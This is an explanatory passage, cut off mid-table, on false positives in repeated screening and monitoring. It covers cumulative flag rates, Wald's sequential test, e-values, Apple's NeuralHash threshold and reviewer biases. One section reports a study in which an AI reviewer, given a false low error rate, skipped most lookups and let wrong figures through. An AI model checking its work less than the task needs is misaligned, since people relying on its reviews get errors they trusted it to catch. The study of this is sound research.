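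The 0.05% is a flag rate, equal to 500 refusals per million queries. It isn't a PPV, because it doesn't show how many of those refusals were justified. Anthropic's summary calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Either way, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%.

The running example's two tests, if independent, also have a combined false-positive rate of 0.05%. Their PPV is 62% when 1,000 cases in a million are real, but would be about 1.6% if only 10 were. Anthropic has not published the number of harmful conversations in its traffic, so the flag rate is compatible with either PPV. Finding the PPV would require examining a sample of the refused conversations.

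## Testing the same person or account repeatedly

Monitoring systems test the same people and accounts repeatedly, so their errors accumulate. Anthropic's figures allow a false-positive rate of at most about 0.05% per query. At that rate, a user who sends 1,000 harmless queries has about a 39% chance of at least one wrong refusal, if every query carries the same independent risk.

With a false-positive rate of $q$ per test, a harmless account's chance of at least one wrong flag in $n$ independent tests is

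$$1-(1-q)^n$$

| False-positive rate per day | Harmless accounts flagged within 30 days | Within a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 31% |
| 1% | 26% | 97% |

Suppose the running example's million cases are accounts, and a company tests each one daily at a threshold with a 0.1% false-positive rate. Within a year, it will have flagged about 306,000 harmless accounts at least once. Even if it also flagged all 1,000 harmful accounts, they would make up only 0.3% of the accounts flagged.

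White and Algeri (2023), in *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, applied the same formula to American screening guidelines for five cancers and six sexually transmitted diseases. They estimated that a woman who follows the guidelines and never has any of these diseases has an 85.5% chance of at least one false positive in her lifetime. The estimate for a man is lower, at 38.9%, mainly because the guidelines don't include repeated breast and cervical screening for men.

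### Ten years of mammograms

Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, analysed nearly 3 million mammograms from 903,495 American women. With annual digital mammography, 8.2% of examinations led to a false-positive recall, in which the radiologist asked for further tests but the woman was not diagnosed with cancer within a year. They estimated that 56.3% of women would have at least one false-positive recall over ten years of annual screening. The formula gives 57.5% for ten independent tests with a false-positive rate of 8.2% each. Screening every two years lowers the ten-year risk to 38.1%, because women have half as many examinations.

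The close match doesn't prove that the rounds are independent. Among women in their forties who had annual tomosynthesis (three-dimensional mammography), the ten-year risk was 31% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67% for those with extremely dense ones, or about 3.6% and 10.6% per examination. In an equal mix of the two groups, the average rate per examination would be 7.1%, from which the formula gives a ten-year risk of 52%. The true figure would be 49%, only three points lower, despite the threefold difference in risk per examination.

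Differences of this size may be hard to detect in pooled data. Njor, Olsen and colleagues (2007), in *Predicting the risk of a false-positive test for women*, found that successive screening rounds were independent in two Danish programmes. Yet *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms* reports that the risk of a false positive over ten rounds was 38% for women with breast symptoms and 17% for women without. The Danish programmes also had far fewer false positives than the American clinics. Njor and colleagues predicted a ten-screen risk of 15.8% to 21.5% in Copenhagen and 8.1% to 9.6% in Fyn, which implies roughly 1% to 2% per screen.

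Stronger dependence changes the total much more. In *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening*, Haug and Coupé (2020) modelled 100,000 people who took a stool test with 98% specificity every year from age 50 to 74. With independent tests, 26,260 had at least one false positive. The number fell to 15,463 when Haug and Coupé assumed that people who had already tested negative had a false-positive rate of 1% instead of 2%. Part of that fall comes from the lower average rate rather than from dependence.

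Dependence can also concentrate the errors in a few accounts without changing the average rate. Suppose 1% of harmless accounts cause all the false flags, and each has a 10% chance of being flagged per day. The average is still 0.1% per day, but over a year the company flags only 1% of harmless accounts instead of 31%. The total number of wrong flags is the same, so each of those accounts collects about 36 of them. Anyone looking for the accounts with the most flags would find these harmless ones.

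### Wald's sequential test

A rule that acts on any single flag ignores all the negative results before and after it. A better rule adds up the evidence from every test, including the negative results. Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for this in the 1940s, and factories used it for quality control.

A weak signal might flag 60% of harmful accounts and 10% of harmless ones each time it runs. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 60%/10%, or 6, and a negative result has a ratio of 40%/90%, or 0.44. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying ratios, so the test keeps a running sum of the logarithms, starting at zero. Each positive adds ln 6, or 1.79, and each negative subtracts 0.81.

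The engineers then choose two error limits. Let $\alpha$ be the largest acceptable chance of a false alarm on a harmless account, here 0.1%, and $\beta$ the largest acceptable chance of missing a real one, here 10%. Wald's boundaries are

$$\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}=\ln\frac{0.9}{0.001}=6.80\qquad\text{and}\qquad\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}=\ln\frac{0.1}{0.999}=-2.30$$

Testing continues while the sum lies between them. If it reaches 6.80 the test ends with a flag, and if it reaches −2.30 the test ends without one. Four straight positives give 7.17, which is enough for a flag, and three straight negatives give −2.43, which is enough to clear the account. With mixed results the test takes longer:

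| Test | Result | Running sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Positive | 1.79 |
| 2 | Negative | 0.98 |
| 3 | Positive | 2.77 |
| 4 | Positive | 4.56 |
| 5 | Positive | 6.36 |
| 6 | Positive | 8.15 (flag) |

The one negative result has delayed the flag by two tests. On average, the procedure needs about five tests for a harmless account and nine for a harmful one. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer tests on average.

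The arithmetic of sequential testing assumes that an account's results are conditionally independent. Suppose a harmless account belongs to a crime novelist whose ordinary writing sets off the signal 40% of the time. Her sum rises by an average of 0.23 per test, so she is more likely than not to be flagged.

### Error limits and the PPV

The false-alarm limit of 0.1% applies to harmless accounts, so the share of flags that are wrong can be much higher. In the running example's pool, the two limits allow 900 right flags and 999 wrong ones, a PPV of 47%. The actual error rates are lower than the limits because the sum usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. With this signal, the test wrongly flags about 0.05% of harmless accounts and misses about 8% of real ones, for a PPV of about 65%.

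To guarantee a PPV, the engineers have to bring in the base rate. Prior odds of 1 to 999 must grow 18,981-fold to reach a probability of 95%, which takes a running sum of 9.85:

| Straight positives | Running sum | Probability that the account is real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 7.17 | 56% |
| 5 | 8.96 | 89% |
| 6 | 10.75 | 98% |

So a flag needs six straight positives instead of four. Raising the upper boundary from 6.80 to 9.85 delays the flag on a typical real account by about four tests. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, reaching the same target would take nine straight positives.

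Wald's test also assumes that an account is either fraudulent or harmless throughout, but someone may use an account innocently for a year and then start committing fraud. A company could allow for this by starting a new round of the test whenever the last one clears the account. With daily checks, a harmless account would go through nearly 80 rounds a year, each with a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, so about 4% of harmless accounts would be flagged within the year.

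The CUSUM chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, handles such changes more directly. It keeps a similar running sum but never lets it fall below zero, so a long innocent history can't offset the evidence of a recent change. But every harmless account will cross the boundary if monitoring goes on long enough, so engineers set the boundary by the average time between false alarms.

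They also have to decide what to do with the sum after a reviewer clears an account. Setting it back to zero may discard real information, because a false positive can still indicate a higher future risk. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* followed 497,343 women in Sweden and found that the risk of breast cancer over 20 years was 11.3% for those who had a false positive at the first mammogram studied, compared with 7.3% for the others.

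### Checking until the result looks significant

The ordinary significance test that many analysts would use for repeated tests keeps the chance of flagging a harmless account to at most 5% only if they fix the number of tests in advance and check once. They would calculate the probability that a harmless account would produce at least as many positives by chance (the p-value), and flag the account if that probability is below 5%.

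Suppose an engineer checks after every test and stops as soon as the count of positives is significant. With the 10% signal, each check has less than a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless account. But each check adds another chance of error, so by the twentieth, about 9% of harmless accounts will have been flagged.

The false-positive rate keeps growing as testing continues. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), under most ordinary tests, someone who keeps collecting data is certain to eventually get a p-value below 5%, even if there is nothing to find. In simulations with 10,000 observations, *Always Valid Inference* (2015) found false-positive rates more than twice the intended level.

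Anytime-valid methods keep the chance of a false flag within a set limit, no matter how often someone checks or when they stop. They use e-values, which are non-negative numbers whose expected value is at most 1 if the account is harmless. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, compares an e-value to a gambler's winnings in a game that is fair when there is nothing to find. A large e-value is therefore evidence that the account is not harmless.

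The likelihood ratios above have this property. A gambler who bets that an account is harmful multiplies her money by 6 after a positive and by 0.44 after a negative. If the account is harmless, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0.44, which equals 1. Ville's inequality, a theorem about such games, limits her chance of ever multiplying her starting stake by $1/\alpha$ to at most $\alpha$. A company that flags an account only when the product of its likelihood ratios reaches 1,000 therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of ever flagging a given harmless account. Under the single-flag rule at the start of this section, the chance was 31% in the first year alone.

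*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that this is Wald's test without the lower boundary. The upper boundary is ln 1,000, or 6.91, so four straight positives are still enough to reach it. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compared ordinary and anytime-valid p-values in a simulation with no real effect, checking results after every 10 survey respondents from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary p-values produced far too many false positives, while anytime-valid ones kept the false positive rate below 5%.

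The guarantee can make real effects harder to detect. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) found that a conventional design with a few planned checks detected real effects more often than e-values did, but that e-values detected them more often under continuous monitoring. Planned checks may therefore work better for someone who will look at an account only at the end of each quarter.

The guarantee also depends on the assumed false-positive rate. If the signal flags 15% of harmless results instead of the assumed 10%, the gambler's money grows by an average of 28% per test on harmless accounts, and the limit on false alarms rises from 0.1% to about 0.9%. An account whose innocent activity sets off the signal more than about 31% of the time will eventually cross the boundary.

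*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) gives a severe example. The researchers replayed real streams of forecasts through sequential detectors designed to limit false alarms, and the detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. A different detector could not help because the data broke the assumptions behind the false-alarm guarantee. The researchers recommend publishing the number of alarms on clean data alongside any such guarantee, as well as checks for dependence.

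When several detectors share errors, their e-values can still be averaged, because the average of e-values is a valid e-value even if they are dependent. Multiplying them would count the shared evidence more than once. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends e-values for continuous safety monitoring partly because they can be averaged this way.

Recent applications mostly monitor models instead of people. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) tests each month whether a bank's risk scores still separate the loans that default from those that don't. It takes the month's number of defaults as given, so a general rise in defaults does not count as evidence against the scores. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies e-values to audits that use earlier results to choose later test cases.

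Lending and fraud systems have the further difficulty that the true outcome may take months to appear. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) proposes anytime-valid methods for judging whether the evidence available in the meantime is enough. It also distinguishes changes that worsen a model's performance from harmless changes in the data, which shouldn't set off a costly response.

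### Apple's 30-image threshold

Counting flags is simpler than keeping a running sum. In August 2021, Apple proposed using a count to search for known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that users upload to iCloud, its storage service. A program called NeuralHash would turn each photo into a code designed to stay the same if the photo was resized or cropped, and compare it with the codes of known images. Encryption would prevent Apple from seeing any matches until an account had about 30. Human reviewers would then examine the matching images before the company reported anyone.

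Apple (2021) tested NeuralHash on 100 million other photographs and found three false matches. It cautiously assumed a much higher rate of one in a million, and chose the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion, even for a photo library larger than any that existed. At one in a trillion, a billion accounts would produce 0.001 wrong flags on average.

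A library of 10,000 photos would contain 0.01 false matches on average. If false matches are independent, a threshold of five would already meet the one-in-a-trillion target for that library, and a threshold of 30 meets it for libraries of up to nearly 6 million photos. Larger libraries are more likely to reach a given threshold by chance because each photo can add to the count but never reduce it. Subtracting something for each non-matching photo would have made little difference to Apple's count. Unlike a negative result from the weak signal above, which is evidence of innocence, one ordinary holiday photo is hardly any evidence about the rest of a library.

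But people take many similar photos. In an extreme case, a user might take photos in bursts of 30 so alike that NeuralHash wrongly matches either all of them or none. A library of 10,000 photos would then have about 333 independent chances of a false match, and one falsely matched burst would be enough to reach the threshold. If each burst has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the chance of a wrong flag is about 1 in 3,000. Nobody has shown that NeuralHash behaves this badly, but the threshold alone can't rule it out.

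Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters* objected that outsiders knew almost nothing about the test photos and that NeuralHash might perform differently on different kinds of images. Apple had separately tested about 500,000 images of adult pornography and found no false matches. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a false-match rate of up to six in a million, which is higher than the supposed worst case. Even at that rate, 30 false matches would be very unlikely in most photo libraries if the errors were independent.

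Independence also does not protect against deliberate attacks. The blog Educated Guesswork discussed how an attacker who knew the algorithm and the hash of a known image could create a harmless-looking picture that matched it. The attacker could then send a victim 30 such pictures. Apple planned to check matches with a second hash before its reviewers saw them, which would make such an attack harder.

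Much of the criticism was about potential misuse rather than error rates. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reports that security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, feared that governments could use the system for mass surveillance. According to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*, some Apple employees also objected. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, so nobody measured how many accounts it would have wrongly flagged.

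### OpenAI's safety summaries

Signs of danger that are hard to see in a single chatbot conversation may become clear across several. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a model trained for safety reasoning that writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or intent to harm others. ChatGPT uses these summaries in later conversations only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

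In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not give the rates before or after. If the 52% is a relative gain, the rate could have risen from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%. The test conversations imitated high-risk situations, so these figures measure something like sensitivity.

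OpenAI published no false-positive rate. It found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary responses written with and without the summaries, which suggests that the summaries seldom make everyday conversations worse. But that test wouldn't show how often ChatGPT becomes too cautious with harmless users who ask about sensitive subjects, such as a nurse asking about overdoses, because those users are a small share of everyday traffic.

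Wald's running sum includes reassuring evidence as well as warning signs. OpenAI describes summaries that note warning signs, and doesn't mention any that record reassuring evidence. If ChatGPT keeps only the warning signs, a note based on one misread message would count against the user until it expires, however many harmless conversations the user has. A mistaken note could also influence how ChatGPT interprets the next conversation, in which case the two judgments wouldn't be independent. The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations, so at least some contained errors.

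## Using human reviewers

In most systems a person examines a flagged case before anyone acts on it. That person is in effect one more test, with a sensitivity and a false-positive rate of their own. In the running example, the detector and an independent second test leave 810 real cases and about 500 harmless ones. Suppose one reviewer judges these cases independently of the tests, and confirms 80% of the real ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Another tends to trust the flag, and confirms 95% and 40%:

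| Reviewer | Real cases confirmed | Harmless cases confirmed | PPV | Overall sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 810 | about 500 | 62% | 81% |
| Independent | 648 | 25 | 96% | 65% |
| Deferring | about 770 | about 200 | 79% | 77% |

The deferring reviewer confirms about 122 real cases that the independent reviewer would have dismissed, but also 175 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if the next step is a polite email, but probably not if it is closing an account.

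The independent reviewer could also reach 95% sensitivity, with fewer wrong confirmations, by confirming on weaker evidence. If this reviewer's impressions follow bell curves like the detector's scores, the false-positive rate would rise to 20%. That gives about 770 correct confirmations and 100 wrong ones, a PPV of 89%. The deferring reviewer makes twice as many wrong confirmations for the same number of real cases.

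A confirmation is weaker evidence when the reviewer defers. It multiplies the odds that a flag is right by only 2.4, compared with 16 (80% divided by 5%) for the independent reviewer. This multiplier, the likelihood ratio, would be 1 for a reviewer who confirmed every flag, so the PPV would stay at 62%.

### Why people miss rare targets

Reviewers' error rates also change with how often they find something, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, rather like X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

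People seem to miss more targets when targets are rare mainly because they raise their threshold for reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a task in which 1% to 30% of displays contained the target and one in which 40% to 60% did. People demanded much more evidence before reporting a rare target (a standardised difference of 1.8, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.1), but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. They therefore also tend to raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. They may also stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each display when targets are rare.

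The average of 1.8 is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which can happen when journals reject small studies that find little. Caruso and colleagues also identified about 140 eligible comparisons but could get usable data for fewer than half. Even so, they expect nearly all future studies to find a shift in the same direction.

Experts are not exempt. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so that cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session:

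| Setting | Share of cases with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic | about 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in prevalence, but the radiologists also knew that the laboratory cases were part of a study. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. A change of threshold doesn't fully explain the results. In a bell-curve model, a threshold high enough to miss 30% of cancers would have cut false positives to about 10%, but the radiologists flagged 20% of the healthy cases. The gap could be chance, since there were only 50 healthy cases, but clinical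 conditions may also have made the radiologists less accurate.

Some kinds of target are far rarer than targets overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, gives a medical parallel in architectural distortion, a sign of breast cancer that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms.

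### What filtering does to the reviewer's queue

Filtering counteracts the prevalence effect. In the running example, the two tests raise the share of real cases from 0.1% to 62%. A reviewer then has little reason to expect the next case to be harmless, and the more likely mistake is to confirm a flag too readily.

Unusual cases stay rare in the filtered queue. If 8 of the 810 real cases are of an unfamiliar kind, such as a new type of fraud, that kind makes up only 0.6% of the queue. Reviewers may well miss it even though they confirm most of the cases they see.

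Feedback affects the threshold too. Caruso and colleagues found a larger prevalence effect in studies where people learned after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people are mostly told that nothing was there, so they learn to expect nothing. Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. In sorting tasks that Caruso and colleagues review, people whose target category became rarer began to include milder examples. A moderator who sees violent content less and less often might start to confirm posts they would once have dismissed. Studies of visual search have not reliably found this widening of the category.

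### Automation bias

Reviewers show automation bias when they accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Researchers coined the term after studying accidents in which pilots relied too heavily on flight computers, according to Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*.

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured the bias among 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, the researchers had made 12 wrong:

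| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but were still wrong more than half the time. Because the task was to choose an exact category, a wrong rating did not always mean the radiologist would have missed a cancer.

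Mikhaylova and colleagues propose that such over-reliance is a form of base-rate neglect, in which the user mistakes the system's sensitivity for the probability that its suggestion is right. This explains errors about rare targets well, but the radiologists' errors less well. The radiologists had the image in front of them and gave it too little weight, which is a different mistake from ignoring how common cancer is.

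A more recent paper, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), tested how a skewed detector affects people who also have base rates to consider. The researchers asked 46 British adults to decide from lists of symptoms whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue. The instructions described colds as the most prevalent human disease and dengue as very rare in Europe. Participants gave an answer, saw a suggestion from an AI tool, and could then change their answer. Each participant used two tools, with 60 cases for each. The researchers had trained one tool on equal numbers of each disease and the other mostly on dengue. They selected the cases so that both tools were right half the time.

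| Average across participants | Balanced tool | Tool trained mostly on dengue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to the tool's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 55% | 12% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the tool was wrong | 58% | 75% |

Participants trusted the skewed tool less, so they ignored most of its good advice. But its advice still doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced tool's advice. As the trials went on, they also chose dengue more often before seeing any advice.

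Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as the tool's bias reinforcing the participants' own neglect of base rates. That is open to doubt, because the cases did not follow European disease rates. Even the balanced set contained the three diseases in similar numbers, so someone who expected one case of dengue in a million would have done badly. The drift in people's first answers is harder to dismiss. It suggests that a reviewer who works with a skewed detector for long enough may take on its bias, even on cases where the score is hidden.

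### Hiding the score and judging first

Engineers can try to limit deference by showing reviewers a case without its score, or by asking for a judgement before revealing the score. The second method does not always prevent deference. In the experiment with the three diseases, participants using the balanced tool who had already given the right answer abandoned it 42% of the time when the tool disagreed.

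Mikhaylova and colleagues note that judging first can also lead people to rely on the system too little. They report that displaying the system's uncertainty has not solved the problem either. In earlier experiments, people felt less confident when the system reported lower confidence in a prediction, but they followed it just as often. Their proposed interface asks the reviewer for a probability, then shows the system's suggestion with its error rates, and then calculates the combined probability. A slider shows how the result changes with the starting probability. They have not tested whether the interface improves decisions.

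The system can also combine the detector's score with the reviewer's judgement after the review, without showing the reviewer the score. Suppose an independent reviewer examines flags directly from the running example's detector. Before the review, flags just above the threshold are right 2.2% of the time, and those in the highest group 82% of the time. A confirmation with a likelihood ratio of 16 raises these figures to about 26% and 99%, so the same confirmation should lead to different responses. If the reviewer has seen the score and relied on it, the calculation counts the score twice.

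Reviewers who can't see the score still know that something flagged each case in the queue, and they soon learn how many of those flags are right. Mixing in some unflagged cases would make a case's presence in the queue a weaker clue, and would also show how many real cases the detector misses.

### New evidence and second readers

A reviewer who sees only what the detector saw is likely to repeat some of its mistakes. Quality-control auditors for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, instead interview households again and collect new information (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). They can therefore discover income from a job the household never reported, which neither software nor a person could find in the original documents. Similarly, someone reviewing a suspicious payment might call the cardholder.

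A second reader adds information even from the same evidence, provided that the two readers' errors are independent. The next table applies the independent reviewer's error rates to each reader. The number of reviews assumes that a second reader sees a case only when the first reader's answer leaves the result open, except in the last row, where two people read everything:

| Rule | Real cases confirmed | Harmless cases confirmed | PPV | Reviews needed |
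| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reader | 648 | 25 | 96% | 1,310 |
| Either of two may confirm | 778 | 49 | 94% | about 1,950 |
| Both must confirm | 518 | about 1 | 99.8% | about 1,980 |
| Two readers, a third settles disagreements | 726 | about 4 | 99.5% | about 2,930 |

If either of two independent readers can confirm a case, they find slightly more real cases than the single deferring reviewer and wrongly confirm about 150 fewer harmless ones. This requires 50% more reviews.

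People's misses are more independent for some targets than for others. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, describe a task in which people looking for a letter T among Ls reliably missed 5% to 10% of the Ts. Missing a T once did little to predict whether the same person would miss it in the same display a second time, so a second look would catch most of the misses. However, *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* found that when displays mixed easier and harder targets, people missed the same target on both viewings almost twice as often as chance predicts (12.8% of displays instead of 6.8%). If two reviewers in the running example shared misses at twice the chance rate, the rule that either may confirm would find about 745 real cases instead of 778.

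Both studies tested the same people twice. Two people with different training might make fewer of the same mistakes. But they might make more if the second knows that the first has confirmed a case, because the second can defer to the first just as a reviewer defers to a detector.

The evidence is mixed on whether a second reader reduces the prevalence effect itself. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment that found a reduction and one that didn't. In the experiment that found no reduction, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, two people searched together, so they were not independent readers. Breast-screening programmes in many countries use two readers, and the MASAI trial in Sweden tested using AI to decide which mammograms need both.

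### Planted cases

Many countries require airports to plant false threats in the X-ray images their screeners examine. Software inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the image of a real bag and tells the screener immediately if they found a planted threat. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training. The method might also keep screeners alert by making threats seem more common.

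Becker and colleagues tested this with 102 students who looked for a T among Ls in displays where only one in ten contained a T. In some blocks, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback. Some students saw these scattered among the original displays, and all of them contained a T. The other students saw them grouped together, and half contained a T. Both versions helped students find more of the Ts in the original displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, and students searched longer before answering that there was no T, taking an average of 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

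The benefit didn't carry over well to different targets. When students looked for either a T or an O, planting mostly Ts helped them mainly with Ts. Eye tracking indicated that planted targets drew attention to similar items but did not make people inspect more items. A last experiment suggested that the planted cases worked by making the target seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

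Planted cases need to look like real ones. CREST's *What Improves People's Ability to Detect Rare Targets*, a guide from a British centre for security research, warns that it may not yet be possible to make planted X-ray images realistic enough. This is easier for fraud and misuse teams, because they can plant old cases whose true status they know. They should still plant several kinds of case, or reviewers will get better only at the kinds they see planted.

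*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tested seven remedies for missing rare targets. Only bursts of common targets with feedback helped people find the rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

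Engineers can also use planted cases to measure reviewers' performance, as Evans and colleagues suggest for radiology. In a queue where 62% of cases are real, the main worry is that reviewers confirm everything, so engineers should plant many harmless cases that the detector wrongly flagged. Out of 50 such cases, the independent reviewer would confirm two or three and the deferring reviewer about 20. That difference is large enough to tell the two apart, and the planted cases add only 4% to a queue of 1,310. If engineers planted only threats, as airport programmes do, both reviewers would score well and the deferring reviewer would score higher.

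### How long to spend on a case

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a model of how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a share $q$ of the items that a reviewer receives contain an error, and finding an error that is there takes $\kappa$ minutes on average. The chance of having found it after $V$ minutes is then

$$1-e^{-V/\kappa}$$

An error that the reviewer finds costs $R$ minutes to repair, and one that gets through costs $c$ minutes later. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average. That stops being true after

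$$V^*=\kappa\ln\frac{q(c-R)}{\kappa}$$

Lijo's example sets $\kappa$ at 5 minutes, $R$ at 10 and $c$ at 600. With those values, checking is not worthwhile if fewer than about 0.85% of items contain an error. In the running example's queue, the errors are wrong flags, which make up 38% of all flags, and the formula gives 19 minutes of checking per case. A reviewer who believed that only 3.8% were wrong would stop after 7.5 minutes, and under the model about 110 wrong flags would get through instead of about 11. The exact minutes depend on the assumed search curve, and the model leaves out the risk of dismissing a real case. But with any search curve, reviewers who think the detector is better than it is will check less and pass more errors.

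Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer. No people took part, and Lijo states that the experiment is not direct evidence about people. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short financial briefs against company filings. Each brief had either no error or one wrong figure, and nine lookups were enough to check every line. The instructions told the reviewer to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check saved time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

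When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it nearly always checked everything or nothing. At a rate of 2%, it made no lookups in three quarters of briefs. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of them, and at 10% and above it always did. Lijo then prepared 40 briefs with an error rate of 30% and told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of them. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40 briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate.

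The false 3% error rate made the reviewer look up fewer lines, but it still corrected every error it exposed by looking up a line. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 briefs, the reviewer noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing. The reviewer was one AI model following costs written into its instructions, so this is weak evidence about how a tired analyst would behave. It is a good reason for anyone who uses an AI model as the reviewer to measure the detector's current error rate before stating one.

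### Queues and staffing

At 10 minutes per case, reviewing all 10,890 of the detector's flags takes 1,815 hours, about a year's work for one person. Reviewing only the 1,310 cases that pass the second test takes about 218 hours. An independent reviewer would confirm 720 real cases among all the flags and 648 among those that pass the second test. Using the second test therefore saves nearly 1,600 hours of review but results in 72 fewer real cases being confirmed.

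A manager who kept the long queue but had only 218 hours would have to allow 72 seconds per case. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the size of the prevalence effect between tasks with and without time limits, and Becker and colleagues report that forcing people to wait before answering doesn't eliminate it. But these results concern how error rates change with prevalence, so they don't show that a reviewer can do in 72 seconds what normally takes 10 minutes.

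Long stretches of harmless cases may make reviewers' attention wander, so that they miss the harmful ones. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute the missed rare targets mainly to wandering attention. If they are right, filtering out harmless cases helps partly because reviewers stay more attentive when they find harmful cases more often.

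Reviewers also need spare capacity. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and cases that arrive at random, the average time a case takes, including the wait, is $1/(1-\rho)$ times the average review time, where $\rho$ is the share of time that the reviewer is busy. If reviews average 10 minutes, a case takes 20 minutes on average when the reviewer is busy half the time, and 100 minutes when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. A small rise in the detector's false-positive rate can therefore cause long delays.

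Chohlas-Wood simulated a staffing decision of this kind for SNAP. From October 2027, American states whose payment error rate is 6% or higher will have to pay part of the programme's benefit costs, so many want experienced staff to check applications before paying. States can use a risk score to choose which applications to check, or they could have a language model flag specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. The simulation used government audit records and these assumptions:

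| | Checking part of a high-risk case | Checking an AI flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per check | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting an error that is there | 50% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are right | no flags | 80% |
| Errors the method can reach | any in the parts checked | 80% of those visible in the documents |

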